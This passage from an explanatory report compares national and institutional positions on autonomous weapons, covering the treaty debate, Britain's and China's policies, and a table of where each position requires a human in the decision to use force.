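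Austria and other supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that existing law does not ensure enough human control. They also fear an arms race, a lower threshold for war and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. As a practical example, they can point to Zaporizhzhia, where a cheap drone needed only a small computer and different software to look for targets.

The same fact makes a treaty hard to enforce, since inspectors could not easily tell from the outside whether a drone was autonomous. Opponents have given other reasons. Russia has long maintained that existing law is sufficient, and India has called a binding treaty premature. In a 2018 paper, the United States argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians, and that governments should therefore not stigmatise the technology. This is Arkin's hypothesis, which remains uncertain without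 a comparison between machines and soldiers.

A binding treaty would probably take longer to negotiate than a political declaration, and the states most likely to use these weapons might not join. The treaty could still affect those states indirectly if their allies and suppliers joined. A declaration might attract more of the major military powers because it would require less of them.

### Britain and China

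In a defence policy published in 2022, Britain does not rule out AI in weapons but considers a weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets unacceptable without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide that involvement by setting the limits within which a weapon operates, and according to the policy, requiring constant supervision could needlessly restrict the weapon. This position is much closer to the American rule than to a requirement of human approval. The British government told Parliament in 2024 that it did not support a new treaty.

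Britain may be changing this policy. The Russian news article *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* (72news.ru) mentions in one line a Financial Times report that Britain might allow AI to choose targets. That line doesn't show what would change, especially since the 2022 policy already leaves room for weapons that select targets within limits set by people.

China sounds stricter because it has supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons since 2018. Its 2022 working paper describes unacceptable weapons as ones that are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. China considers other autonomous weapons acceptable if people keep control and can suspend them at any time.

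If the ban applies only to weapons with all five characteristics, it covers almost none. Kokhanovskyy described the quadcopters near Bakhmut as lethal and impossible to recall, but he did not suggest that they kept learning. They also fail China's test for acceptable weapons because nobody could suspend them, so they fit neither category. An army could also avoid the ban by adding an off switch. China would then require that a person be able to stop an attack, but not that anyone approve it.

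### Where each position requires a person

The table compares these positions at the four decision points. An empty cell means the text or statement does not settle the matter. The entries for the ICRC and China describe rules they propose for every state, and Anthropic's entry describes what it wanted from a contract.

| Position | Certification | Rules of engagement | Launch | Individual attack |
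|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senior officials approve most autonomous weapons twice | Users must follow them | A person uses the weapon with appropriate care | No approval required for autonomous weapons |
| Targeting doctrine (April 2026) | | Commanders set priorities and intended effects | Commanders are responsible for timing | Humans initiate action today; AI may do so in future while people monitor |
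| Pentagon's public statement (2026) | | | | A human is in the loop for "critical" decisions |
| Senate defence bill (2026) | Pentagon shares safety tests with Congress | Human judgement in planning attacks, at an undefined level | | |
| Anthropic's condition (2026) | AI must first become reliable enough | | | A human makes the final decision to use force |
| Britain's policy (2022) | | People can set the weapon's limits | Involvement appropriate to the context | No general requirement of approval |
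| China's proposal (2022) | No weapons with the five unacceptable characteristics | | People keep control | A person must be able to stop the weapon |
| ICRC's proposed treaty | No unpredictable weapons | Limits on permitted targets | Limits on area and duration | A person must choose any human target |
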